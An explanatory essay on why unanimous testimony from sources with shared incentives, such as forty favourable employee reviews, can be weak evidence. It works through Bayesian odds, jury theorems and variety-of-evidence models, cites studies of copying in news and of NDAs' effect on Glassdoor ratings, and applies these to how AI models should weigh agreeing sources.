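# Teaching language models to discount unanimous testimony from sources with shared incentives

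## Why can many sources agree and still be weak evidence?

Testimony is a statement by a person or organisation that someone offers or uses as evidence for a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that much of what people know about history, science, politics and one another comes from testimony. When several witnesses give the same account, most people take the agreement as a further reason to believe it, and they are often right. The agreement is weaker evidence when all the witnesses stand to gain or lose by the same answer.

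Suppose a user weighing a job offer asks an AI assistant whether the company is a good employer. The assistant finds forty reviews, all favourable and all written by current employees. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every reviewer draws a salary from the company and may expect trouble if a manager recognises the author of a complaint. The reviewers have a shared incentive, which is a reward or penalty that pushes every source in a group towards the same statement, whether or not it is true.

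Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may rely on testimony. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while non-reductionists grant a presumptive right to believe what people say. On either view, an unanswered reason to think the statement false or unlikely (a "defeater") removes the justification for believing it, and a salary that depends on the company's goodwill may plausibly count as one. Forty reviewers under pressure may still provide some evidence, but neither view specifies how much, and working that out requires probability.

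Language models encounter testimony like this both in training and in use. Their training text contains reviews, endorsements and press releases, often with no record of who employed or paid the writer. An assistant with a search tool retrieves more of them when it answers. When several AI agents divide up a task, one agent receives reports from the others, and those reports may all be based on the same forty reviews. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) studies this problem in news, using one model that keeps training on a stream of articles and another that reads the articles in its prompt and decides which claims to let through.

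### What one review is worth

The assistant's prior is the probability it gives a claim before reading any evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. Suppose half of all companies of this sort are good employers, so the prior that a given company is one is 50%. The likelihood ratio determines how much the evidence changes that probability. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose also that 80% of employee reviews are favourable at good employers and 40% are at bad ones, since plenty of people get on fine at a bad employer. One favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2.

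The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. A horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance, to take the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). In this form the theorem is a single multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A prior of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. One favourable review doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a posterior of 67%. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives log-odds, so each update adds to the total instead of multiplying it. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and every piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains.

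So forty favourable reviews would add forty bits, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1 trillion. An assistant that began at a million to one against the company would end at roughly a million to one in its favour. Nobody should be that sure of any employer because of a review page, so something in the calculation must be wrong.

One possible mistake is multiplying the sources' likelihood ratios together. MIT's course notes *Bayesian Updating* (2014) quote the textbook author David MacKay's view that a jury should generally multiply together the likelihood ratios of each *independent* piece of evidence. The evidence must be conditionally independent, which means that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one source's report doesn't change the probability of another's. Suppose the company is a bad employer. The reviews are conditionally independent if the second has a 40% chance of being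 favourable whatever the first reviewer wrote, but not if a favourable first review raises that chance to 90%.

Correlation between reviews does not by itself weaken them as evidence. With the numbers above, the chance that any one review is favourable is 60% before the assistant has read anything, and it rises to 67% after the assistant reads a first favourable review, because the company now looks better. Similarly, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) argue in *Independent Opinions?* that competent jurors' opinions ought to be correlated, since they all respond to the same facts. Agreement becomes weaker evidence when some correlation remains after the facts are held fixed.

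When only two sources agree, it makes a modest difference whether they are independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines students who each answer five out of six logic questions correctly, so we should be about .83 confident in one student's answer. If a second student reaches the same answer independently, both are right with probability 25/36 and both wrong with probability 1/36, so our confidence should rise to 25/26, or about .96. If the second student copied the first, it should stay at .83. The mistake is larger with forty sources, because treating copies as independent then counts one piece of evidence as forty.

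Mistakes of this kind show up as poor calibration, a mismatch between how confident an assistant says it is and how often its claims are true. When a well-calibrated assistant gives claims 90%, nine in ten of them are true. Suppose an assistant says it is nearly certain that each of a hundred companies is a good employer, each with forty favourable employee reviews, and thirty turn out to be bad employers. It should have given each company 70%.

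### Four reasons why sources agree

Researchers have classified the dependence between sources in several ways. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, describe investigators of a warehouse fire and vary whether the second investigator has seen the first one's report, whether both examine the same oil-soaked rag, and whether both work for the same company. The paper also lists the motives that members of a political party share, but only alongside shared data and shared education. For the forty reviews, it helps to separate shared incentives from other kinds of dependence because they need a different remedy.

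Copying is the simplest case. Perhaps someone in the personnel department circulated a model review and thirty-nine people pasted it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out why this adds nothing, using a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the event that the guru holds the claim H, and Y that a follower does. The likelihood ratio of the two together is

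$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the right-hand fraction is 1/1 and only the guru's own ratio remains. The fraction also cancels for a follower who agrees only some of the time, if the chance of agreeing is the same whether H is true or false, such as 0.8 in both cases or 0.4 in both. The second source's agreement adds support for H only if that agreement is more likely when H is true than when it is false.

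Jennifer Lackey has argued that dependent opinions can still carry weight, for instance when the copier first checks the answer. Barnett replies that such a copier might have disagreed, so the agreement was not guaranteed. Using Barnett's figures, if the second student catches half of the first one's errors and never changes a correct answer, confidence in their shared answer is 10/11, or about .91, which falls between the values for blind copying and for independence.

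Copying is also common. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of 150 linked pairs that they labelled, 52 were the same news-agency story and 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by boilerplate such as login pages.

People who write independently may still rely on the same information. Suppose the forty employees all praised the company's pay after attending a presentation in which management compared it with competitors' pay. If the comparison was wrong, all forty are wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a team of doctors who all rely on one pregnancy test, which gives a false negative. Adding doctors helps the team read the test correctly but doesn't correct the false result.

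Later reports from the same source can still add evidence. For example, two specialists who examine the same technical data separately can catch each other's mistakes. In the exact calculations in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a new report from the same parent source also adds evidence, but whether a repeated report is a verbatim copy or a paraphrase makes no difference.

A shared incentive can also make sources agree, even when nobody copied or relied on a common document. Each of the forty reviewers thought alone about their own job, but each also thought about who might read the review. Dietrich and Spiekermann's closest example is sunny weather that puts every juror in a forgiving mood. Even if we already know the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote for "innocent" is a sign of sunshine, and so raises the chance that the next juror votes the same way. The weather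 is a common cause that carries no information about the crime, and fear of a manager can affect reviews in the same way.

Such causes limit how much adding more sources can help. In the classical jury theorem, the chance that a majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version in which circumstances make some problems "hard", so that each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. The majority's chance of being right then approaches the share of problems that are easy, so if three problems in ten are hard, even a very large jury is right only about seven times in ten.

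The last possibility is selection, which affects what experiences people write down, publish and keep. Suppose a hundred people have worked at the company, sixty were miserable and left, and the review page shows only current staff. The forty who remain may be candid, independent and correct about their own experience. The page is still misleading, because it would look much the same if the other sixty had not been miserable and left. Goldman describes a similar problem in expert communities, where excluding certain viewpoints can mean that nobody gathers relevant evidence.

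Incentives and selection are easy to confuse in real data. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The percentages alone don't show why the rates differ. Researchers with company funding may have softened their conclusions, companies may have mostly sponsored drugs that looked promising, and unwelcome results may have gone unpublished.

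### What removing duplicates repairs

Since copying is so common, the obvious remedy is to find the duplicates and keep one of each. Suppose twenty-eight of the forty reviews were pasted from the other twelve. If those twelve are honest and independent, the assistant should count twelve bits of evidence instead of forty, or odds of about 4,000 to 1, because the copies add no evidence.

The remedy depends on recognising the copies, which is difficult. The detector that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which looks for names, figures and quotations that the earlier article lacks, caught 91% of one model's rewrites. But it flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of ordinary news articles that drew on the same source, because a journalist who works from a press release usually adds a few details.

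Now suppose that none of the forty reviews is a copy. One employee praises the flexible hours, another the canteen, and a third a helpful team leader. Every review is true and written from experience, but all forty employees keep quiet about the unpaid overtime. A filter for duplicates would remove nothing, and a test for new details would count forty separate sources, since each review does contain something new.

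In a made-up example, fear of being recognised raises the share of favourable reviews to 97% at good employers and 95% at bad ones. Each favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02. Multiplying forty of these ratios gives 2.3, which takes the assistant from 50% to 70%. Forty frightened reviewers together provide about as much evidence as one candid reviewer, whose ratio was 2. This is worse than copying, which leaves the original review with its full value. Multiplying the ratios is valid here because the reviews are still conditionally independent when the pressure is known and fixed. The mistake in the trillion-to-one figure would be using a ratio of 2 for each review.

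Sources can agree without adding to the evidence even if they have never been in contact. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if they all discovered it separately, their unanimous verdict deserves a confidence of .9, the same as one person's, because anyone who knew about the method could have predicted that they would agree. Barnett's test is to ask, before looking at the opinions, how likely the sources were to agree anyway. Forty employees who fear their manager are quite likely to agree whether the company is good or bad.

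The closest thing to this in the news experiments is what Metales and colleagues call collusion, where separate outlets coordinate on a false claim without copying one another. When they showed a judge model called phi4 only one report per group of copies, it accepted 33% of the copied lies instead of 57%. Against collusion, it accepted 60% either way. The collusion result follows from the design, since there were no copies to remove, and they list collusion as an open problem. Employees can agree without colluding, since each can work out alone what is safe to write.

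Using the figures of 97% and 95% requires information about the pressure that the assistant usually lacks. Without it, the problem is the same as with the jurors and the weather, because each favourable review is partly evidence of a good employer and partly evidence that employees are afraid to complain. Unanimity itself suggests pressure. If 80% of reviews at good employers are favourable and people write independently, all forty reviews of a good employer would be favourable about once in 7,500 times. Under the pressure described above, this would happen nearly three times in ten. How much the assistant should discount the reviews depends on how likely the pressure was to begin with.

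## How much should unanimity count when the sources share a pressure?

The assistant cannot see whether the forty employees are under pressure. But it can estimate the probability that they are and the probability that the company is a good employer, and use the reviews to update both.

### A model with two states

Suppose a pressure is active with probability *p*. When it is active, every employee writes a favourable review regardless of the company's quality. When it is not, employees write candidly and independently, and each review is favourable with probability *a* at a good employer and *b* at a bad one. This pressure is stronger than the 97% and 95% in the earlier example because it leaves the reviews with no information, but it keeps the algebra short.

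A page with *n* favourable reviews and no complaints can arise in two ways. Either the pressure is active, or it isn't and *n* candid employees were all pleased. Adding the two probabilities for a good employer, and dividing by the same sum for a bad one, gives the likelihood ratio of the whole page:

$$\frac{p + (1-p)\,a^n}{p + (1-p)\,b^n}$$

Take *p* = 0.2, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, with a prior of 50% that the company is a good employer. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any real review site.

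| Favourable reviews, no complaints | Ratio if candid and independent | Ratio if pressure is possible | Probability of a good employer | Probability of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.91 | 66% | 31% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.62 | 72% | 41% |
| 3 | 19 | 2.75 | 73% | 48% |
| 5 | 135 | 2.29 | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | about 18,000 | 1.43 | 59% | 82% |
| 20 | about 330 million | 1.05 | 51% | 98% |

The ratios in the middle column peak at three reviews and then fall towards 1, so that ten favourable reviews are weaker evidence than one. At a ratio of 1, the reviews would provide no evidence, and the assistant's confidence would be at its original 50%.

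The ratio changes direction at the fourth review because, after three favourable reviews, another is more likely at a bad employer than at a good one. Three candid employees of a bad employer would all write favourable reviews only about 3% of the time. So if the employer is bad, there is a 90% chance that pressure produced the first three reviews, and a 93% chance that the fourth will be favourable too. If the employer is good, the first three reviewers were probably candid. Even at a good employer, candid employees complain one time in five, so the chance of another favourable review is only 87%.

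The height of the peak depends on *p*. The top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below *p*, so the ratio for a unanimous page never exceeds 1/*p*, however many people write. When *p* is 1%, the ratio peaks at 27 after five reviews and falls to 12 after ten. Starting from even odds, the assistant could reach a thousand to one on unanimity alone only if it put the chance of pressure below one in a thousand.

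### Witnesses who agree too well

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same structure, which they call a hidden failure state. Their simplest example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time if the pot is British and 30% if it is Italian. But one pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element to its clay, and those pots test positive 90% of the time whichever country they come from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests. Further positive tests lower it towards 50%, because they make that workshop the better explanation.

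Gunn and colleagues then turned to police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. They took their error rates from experiments with staged crimes, where witnesses missed the real culprit 48% of the time and 80% picked somebody even when the culprit was absent. If witnesses who pick wrongly in a culprit-absent parade of six choose at random, each witness has about a 13% chance of picking an innocent suspect. They also assumed that some parades are biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that 90% of witnesses in a biased parade pick the suspect, guilty or not.

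If one parade in a hundred is biased and half of suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The 90% and the rates of bias are assumptions, though the paper suggests that real parades are probably biased more often than one time in a hundred.

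The paper makes a bigger simplification by treating every parade as either fair or badly biased. It acknowledges that the results depend heavily on how bias is distributed, and that it lacked the data to model degrees of bias. Workplaces raise the same difficulty, since most presumably involve some pressure but are not wholly ruled by it.

If pressure leaves a little information in the reviews, as with the earlier 97% and 95%, the ratio in the two-state model peaks at 3.1 after three reviews, falls to 1.6 at around the eighteenth, and then rises, reaching 2.3 at forty. By then the assistant is practically certain of the pressure and is relying on the little information that frightened people's reviews still contain. That is why it arrives at the same 2.3 as in the earlier calculation, where the pressure was certain from the start. Gunn and colleagues describe the same dip and recovery for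 tests that contamination makes less accurate but not useless.

### When bad employers apply more pressure

So far the model has made pressure equally likely at good and bad employers, which seems doubtful because a company with unpaid overtime has more to hide. If *p* takes one value when the claim is true and another when it is false, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous page approaches the first value divided by the second as the page gets longer.

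Suppose the chance of pressure is 0.1 at a good employer and 0.4 at a bad one. The likelihood ratio then peaks at only 1.5, after two favourable reviews, and falls slightly below 1 by the fifth. After ten, it is 0.49, which lowers the assistant's probability that the employer is good from 50% to 33%. As favourable reviews accumulate, the ratio approaches 0.25 and the probability approaches 20%. So a long page of only favourable reviews should lower the assistant's estimate of the company.

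Alternatively, perhaps the companies that ask every employee for a review are mostly those proud of their working conditions. Unanimity would then be a lasting but modest point in the company's favour. In the pot example, if 80% of the pots with the added element are British, the probability that this one is British approaches 80% as positive tests accumulate.

Once there are many reviews, their number therefore matters less than whether bad employers pressure their staff more than good ones do. The assistant needs to know this, and a general suspicion of incentives isn't enough to settle it.

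### What one complaint is worth

In the two-state model, employees under pressure never complain, so a single complaint proves that there is no pressure. Nine favourable reviews and one complaint can then be multiplied out as candid evidence:

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^9 \times \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 1{,}900$$

Ten favourable reviews had a ratio of 1.43. Changing one of them to a complaint makes the page more than a thousand times stronger as evidence that the company is good.

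That figure is unreliable because it depends on how often employees under pressure still complain. Nine favourable reviews and one complaint have a ratio of about 7 if employees complain 2% of the time, and about 100 if they complain 0.1% of the time. It's hard to see how anyone could know which rate applies to a particular company. The ranking of the two pages is more reliable, since the page with one complaint has a higher ratio than the unanimous page at both rates. But a company that understood this could arrange for one mild complaint.

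Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, needed a majority of at least two to convict, but a defendant whom all the judges condemned went free. Gunn and colleagues modelled such a court using estimated error rates for modern juries, which wrongly convict 14% of the time and wrongly acquit 25% of the time. They assumed that in a biased trial each judge votes guilty with probability 95%. If half of defendants are guilty and one trial in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt is 99% after a vote of 20 to 3, 79% after 22 to 1, and 59% after 23 to 0.

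According to the paper, the exact curves are unlikely to be right, partly because judges talk to one another. The Talmud also gives a different reason for the rule, that the court must put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour. Still, the calculation suggests that a system that accepts a claim once enough sources agree may also need an upper limit, beyond which it sends the claim for checking.

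### Counting sources by their correlation

Statisticians who combine expert opinions often use a gentler discount. They grant that the experts' errors are correlated and work out the effective number of sources, meaning how many independent experts would carry as much information. If every pair of *n* sources has errors with correlation *r*, the effective number is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. If the correlation is *r*, no number of sources can be worth more than 1/*r* independent ones, which is 3.3 in this case.

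Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, and credits Clemen and Winkler with a general treatment of experts who share backgrounds, methods or data. (A Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara extends the term to extra reports that add no information.) The derivation treats each report as the truth plus two errors, one shared by all the sources and one private to each source. Averaging many reports cancels the private errors but leaves the shared one, and *r* is the fraction of the error variance that is shared. The formula is exact only when the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of sources is equally correlated.

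To test this, Bara had a small language model read memos about invented companies and estimate their revenue. The figures in each memo were somewhat inaccurate. When a pooling rule treated 32 readings of a single memo as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 26% of the time, compared with 94% for one reading. A rule that accounted for the shared memo stayed between 85% and 94%, still falling short because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. Accounting for the shared memo alone makes 32 readings equivalent to about three independent ones. The misreadings had a measured correlation of 0.72, and accounting for that too reduces the equivalent to little more than one.

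This formula would overstate the evidence from unanimous employee reviews. In the two-state example, any two reviews of the same bad employer have a correlation of about 0.3, so ten of them would count as 2.7 candid reviews. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 14, ten times the correct 1.43. The formula uses only the number of sources and how correlated they tend to be, not what they wrote on this occasion. It therefore gives ten unanimous reviews the same effective number as ten mixed ones, even though mixed reviews show that people felt free to complain and unanimous ones suggest that they didn't.

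Shared information fits the formula better. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a thunderstorm after hearing a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. Alex's prediction alone raises confidence in a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's agreement raises it to 82% if the two heard different forecasts and to 76% if they heard the same one. If more friends who heard that same forecast agreed, confidence could rise towards 80% but no further, because they would only be confirming what the forecaster had predicted. Unanimous agreement therefore raises confidence up to a limit when sources share information, but can bring it back down when they share a pressure.

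### Juries of any size

The classical jury theorem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It states that the majority verdict of a large enough jury is almost certain to be correct if each juror is more likely than not to be right, all are equally competent, and their chances of being right are independent. For example, if each of 101 jurors is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

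Secret ballots don't make votes independent, because voters who never influence one another still have common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Votes are independent once those causes are held fixed, but most jurors then get some problems wrong, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call hard problems. Judging a bad employer from the reviews of frightened staff is a hard problem, since nearly every review is misleading.

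Some kinds of dependence do less damage than others. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, note that earlier models of juries with opinion leaders or schools of thought mostly kept Condorcet's conclusion. A larger jury still approached certainty, though more slowly, as long as the votes weren't too highly correlated. In their own model, all the jurors see the same evidence, and the facts affect their votes only through it. Sometimes that evidence would mislead even an ideal observer, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. As with the doctors who shared one pregnancy test, adding jurors can improve only the reading of the evidence, so the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, rather than certainty.

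Unanimity doesn't remove that limit. Suppose half of defendants are guilty, and the evidence points to the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Even a unanimous guilty vote from an infinitely large jury then makes guilt only 90% likely, so a court that requires 95% can never convict. Dietrich and List prove the more general result that a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

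Jury theorems concern how often the majority is right over many cases, which can make a crowd look more reliable than it is in a particular case. In the two-state example, the majority of a very large group of reviewers is right about every good employer and about the 80% of bad employers that apply no pressure. With equal numbers of good and bad employers, the majority is therefore right 90% of the time. But all of its errors occur on pages where the reviews are unanimous. When the assistant sees a long page of unbroken praise, the majority verdict has a 50% chance of being right.

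### Does it help to find different sources?

One response to a shared pressure is to look for sources whose pressures are separate. In the two-state model, suppose each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of being under pressure, so that a single favourable review has a ratio of 1.91. If all ten reviewers are under pressure together or not at all, ten favourable reviews have a ratio of 1.43. If five are employees who share one pressure and five are contractors who share another, independent of the first, the ratio is 5.2. If each reviewer's pressure is independent of the others', the ratio is about 640. Ten biased reviewers can therefore provide strong evidence when their biases are independent.

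The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the facts. In one example, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive report 20% of the time. Two positive reports from the same instrument raise confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one from each of two separate instruments raises it only to 77%. A randomiser would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so getting two from the same instrument suggests that it is reliable.

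This exception is little help to someone reading employee reviews. Bovens and Hartmann show that it arises only if an unreliable source would give a positive report less than half the time, whereas employees who fear their manager give one nearly every time.

A randomiser is also an odd way to represent a biased source, because two reports from one biased instrument should be wrong in the same direction. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomiser with a source that is systematically biased one way or the other, which is much closer to a shared incentive. In his model, two sources with fully independent reliability always provide more support than two whose reliability is fully shared. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, confirmed this result in a richer model, but found that other kinds of variety can still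 weaken the support, even when the source is probably reliable.

Their example is easiest to follow with a single informant who works at the company. Suppose the informant has a 75% chance of being reliable and an 8% chance of always giving good news. The informant reports that the company offers paid sabbaticals, a perk found at a third of good employers and 1% of bad ones. Confidence in the company rises from 50% to 79%. The informant then reports that the company also shares its profits, which is equally rare, and confidence falls to 67%. Only about 11% of good employers offer both perks, whereas an informant who always gives good news would report both every time. The probability that the informant always gives good news rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If the informant had instead repeated the report about sabbaticals, confidence would have stayed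 at 79%.

Praise that covers many separate points can be more suspicious than praise that repeats one. Claveau and Grenier found that, when reliability was fully shared, reporting on a second point gave weaker support than repeating the first in 28% of the range of settings they explored. They call the thesis that varied evidence gives stronger support an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) observes that both ways of modelling an unreliable source make its reports wholly irrelevant to the hypothesis, and proposes an alternative. Osimani and Landes conclude in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. The two-state model supports this, because confidence recovered once frightened employees could reveal a little of the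 truth. For the forty reviews, the practical advice is still to prefer sources whose incentives differ, since a second review site adds little if the same manager reads both.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a common error

All of these calculations assume that we know how the sources depend on one another, which the assistant generally can't work out from the reviews alone. Bara gives a short proof of this using a case like that of Barnett's two students, who gave the same answer whether or not one had copied. If two matching reports are each right 70% of the time, confidence should be 70% if one is a copy and about 84% if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same confidence in both cases, so it will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

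Having many more reports doesn't help. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider AI agents that screen items and pass some to a human expert. The agents may have learned similar representations of the items, so their outputs reflect an item's merit only through that shared representation. If the representation stays fixed, changing which items are good doesn't change the outputs. The same agreement can therefore occur whether the agents are right or wrong, and no statistic based only on their outputs can distinguish the two cases. Adding agents also can't reduce the error below a certain level unless the shared representation determines the right answer.

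In the worked example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The nominations alone could not show how many of the 200 papers were acceptable, because they would have looked the same if all of them had been, or none.

The theorem doesn't contradict the two-state model, in which unanimity made pressure more probable, because in that model the assistant already knew how candid employees write and how common pressure is. If it knew neither but had read the review pages of ten thousand companies, it could count how many pages have only praise, how many have about 80% praise and how many have about 30%. But the reviews wouldn't show what share of the companies with only praise are good employers. That share is the probability the assistant should give that a company is a good employer after reading a long unanimous page. It could be 50% if pressure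 is unrelated to the truth, or 20% if bad employers apply more pressure.

Statistical methods that estimate annotators' error rates without knowing the right answers have the same limit. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, fits a hidden variable that explains the pattern of agreement. Chang and Zhang point out that treating this variable as the truth is an assumption that can't be tested from the outputs. With employee reviews, the hidden variable could equally be fear of the manager.

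Correlation doesn't identify the cause of the agreement either. Pilditch and colleagues show that three sources may agree because they relied on the same evidence, conferred or had similar backgrounds, and that all three causes can produce the same correlation. The problem gets worse when reports come second-hand. In their example, a third friend, Danny, hears from Alex and Jessie and passes on only a conclusion. He predicts a storm 70% of the time when both friends do, 30% when neither does, and 50% when they disagree. His prediction of a storm raises confidence in one to 57%, whether Alex and Jessie heard one forecast or two. An assistant that receives only another agent's summary of the forty reviews has the same problem, because the summary may omit evidence of whether the reviews were independent.

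To judge how much unanimity should count, the assistant needs evidence from outside the agreeing group. If someone investigates a random sample of the companies with unanimous pages, the assistant can learn what share of them are good employers. Learning how many good employers have mixed pages requires a sample of the companies with mixed pages too. Chang and Zhang similarly recommend that, in AI screening, experts judge a random sample of the items the agents rejected. In their example, judging 192 of the 800 rejected papers would be enough to estimate, to within 50 papers and with 95% confidence, how many acceptable papers the agents missed. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of agents, so a page with four thousand reviews needs no more checking than a page with forty.

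## How far do incentives change what employees, fans and paid reviewers say?

The figures of 97% and 95% for frightened employees were illustrations. To find real ones, researchers look for cases where the pressure changes but the facts stay the same, such as when a survey becomes more private, a law protects people who complain, or someone pays for accurate answers. Any change in what people say gives an estimate of how much the pressure mattered.

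Someone who gives a blender they haven't used a five-star review in exchange for a refund is lying. An employee who praises the canteen but leaves out the unpaid overtime misleads readers without saying anything false. A football fan who predicts that their weak team will win may sincerely believe it because they want it to happen.

The blender review has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the seller would have bought the same review for a bad blender. An employee who shades the truth usually still gives some information, since even a cautious employee needs something true to praise. A sincere fan's predictions can also be informative if they rise and fall with the team's form, and a reader who knows how optimistic the fan usually is can correct for it. Anonymity may help a frightened employee speak, but it doesn't change what a sincere fan says, because the fan already says what they believe.

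### Fear of retaliation at work

The most direct measurement comes from an experiment at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, described in VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023). Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers and asked whether their supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually. For a random group of workers, the survey system automatically recorded some "no" answers as "yes", so any worker in that group could deny having complained.

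The researchers could still estimate how many people had complained, because they knew how many answers the system had changed. Suppose 6 workers in 100 report harassment and the system changes a fifth of the other 94 answers to reports of harassment. It records about 25 complaints, and subtracting the roughly 19 artificial ones leaves 6.

When interviewers asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues found that the deniable method increased reports of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. Direct questions therefore missed about three-tenths of the threats and nearly three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers would report with the deniable method.

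If 74% of physically harassed workers deny it when asked directly, and all other workers truthfully deny it, one denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.74, or about 1.3, in favour of "no harassment". If harassed workers always spoke up, one denial would rule out harassment. The true ratio is probably even closer to 1, since some harassed workers may have kept quiet under the deniable method as well.

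The interviewers had promised everyone confidentiality, but that alone had not removed the fear. Spending extra time building trust and leaving out questions that identified the worker's team did not significantly increase reporting either. But this was one company, and the accusations were serious and against a direct supervisor. Employees probably hide minor complaints, such as a dull canteen, less often than they hide an assault.

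The best evidence on ordinary workplace reviews comes from changes in the law on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which restrict what workers may reveal and cover an estimated 57% of the US workforce. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, barred companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied how these laws affected Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers from one to five stars. They checked whether ratings changed more in industries where NDAs are common, and compared the result with states that had not changed their laws.

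Ratings fell by about 5% in an industry with average NDA use. In the version published in 2026, the fall was about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). A 6% fall from an average of about 3.3 stars is about a fifth of a star. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the "Cons" section of reviews grew about 8% longer while the "Pros" section stayed the same length. This fits shading, because workers added criticism without cutting back their praise.

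A fifth of a star is probably less than the full effect of fear, since the laws covered only unlawful conduct and managers could still retaliate in other ways. But first-time reviewers accounted for most of the change, so part of it came from a change in who chose to write. Sockin and colleagues also attribute 20–30% of the effect to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed.

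Ratings fell mostly at companies where they were already low, which the average doesn't show. This suggests that the silence had made bad employers look more like good ones, which pulls a likelihood ratio towards 1. It doesn't prove that bad employers apply more pressure, because the same contract hides more criticism at companies where employees have more to criticise.

Workers' attempts to hide their identity are weaker evidence of fear. In *What's the Inside Scoop?*, a study of 6.6 million Glassdoor reviews, Sockin and Sojourner (2020) found that people who anonymised their job title rated their employers 0.38 stars lower. Between reviews by the same person, the gap was 0.24 stars. People who left the title blank gave ratings only 0.04 stars lower. In negative reviews, current employees left the title blank 3.2 percentage points more often than former employees. These differences don't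 show what the same people would have written without fear.

An assistant that turned from reviews to newspapers might run into the same pressure, because journalists, like review sites, depend on employees who are willing to talk. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs about misconduct, there was more news about the affected companies, and its tone was significantly more negative.

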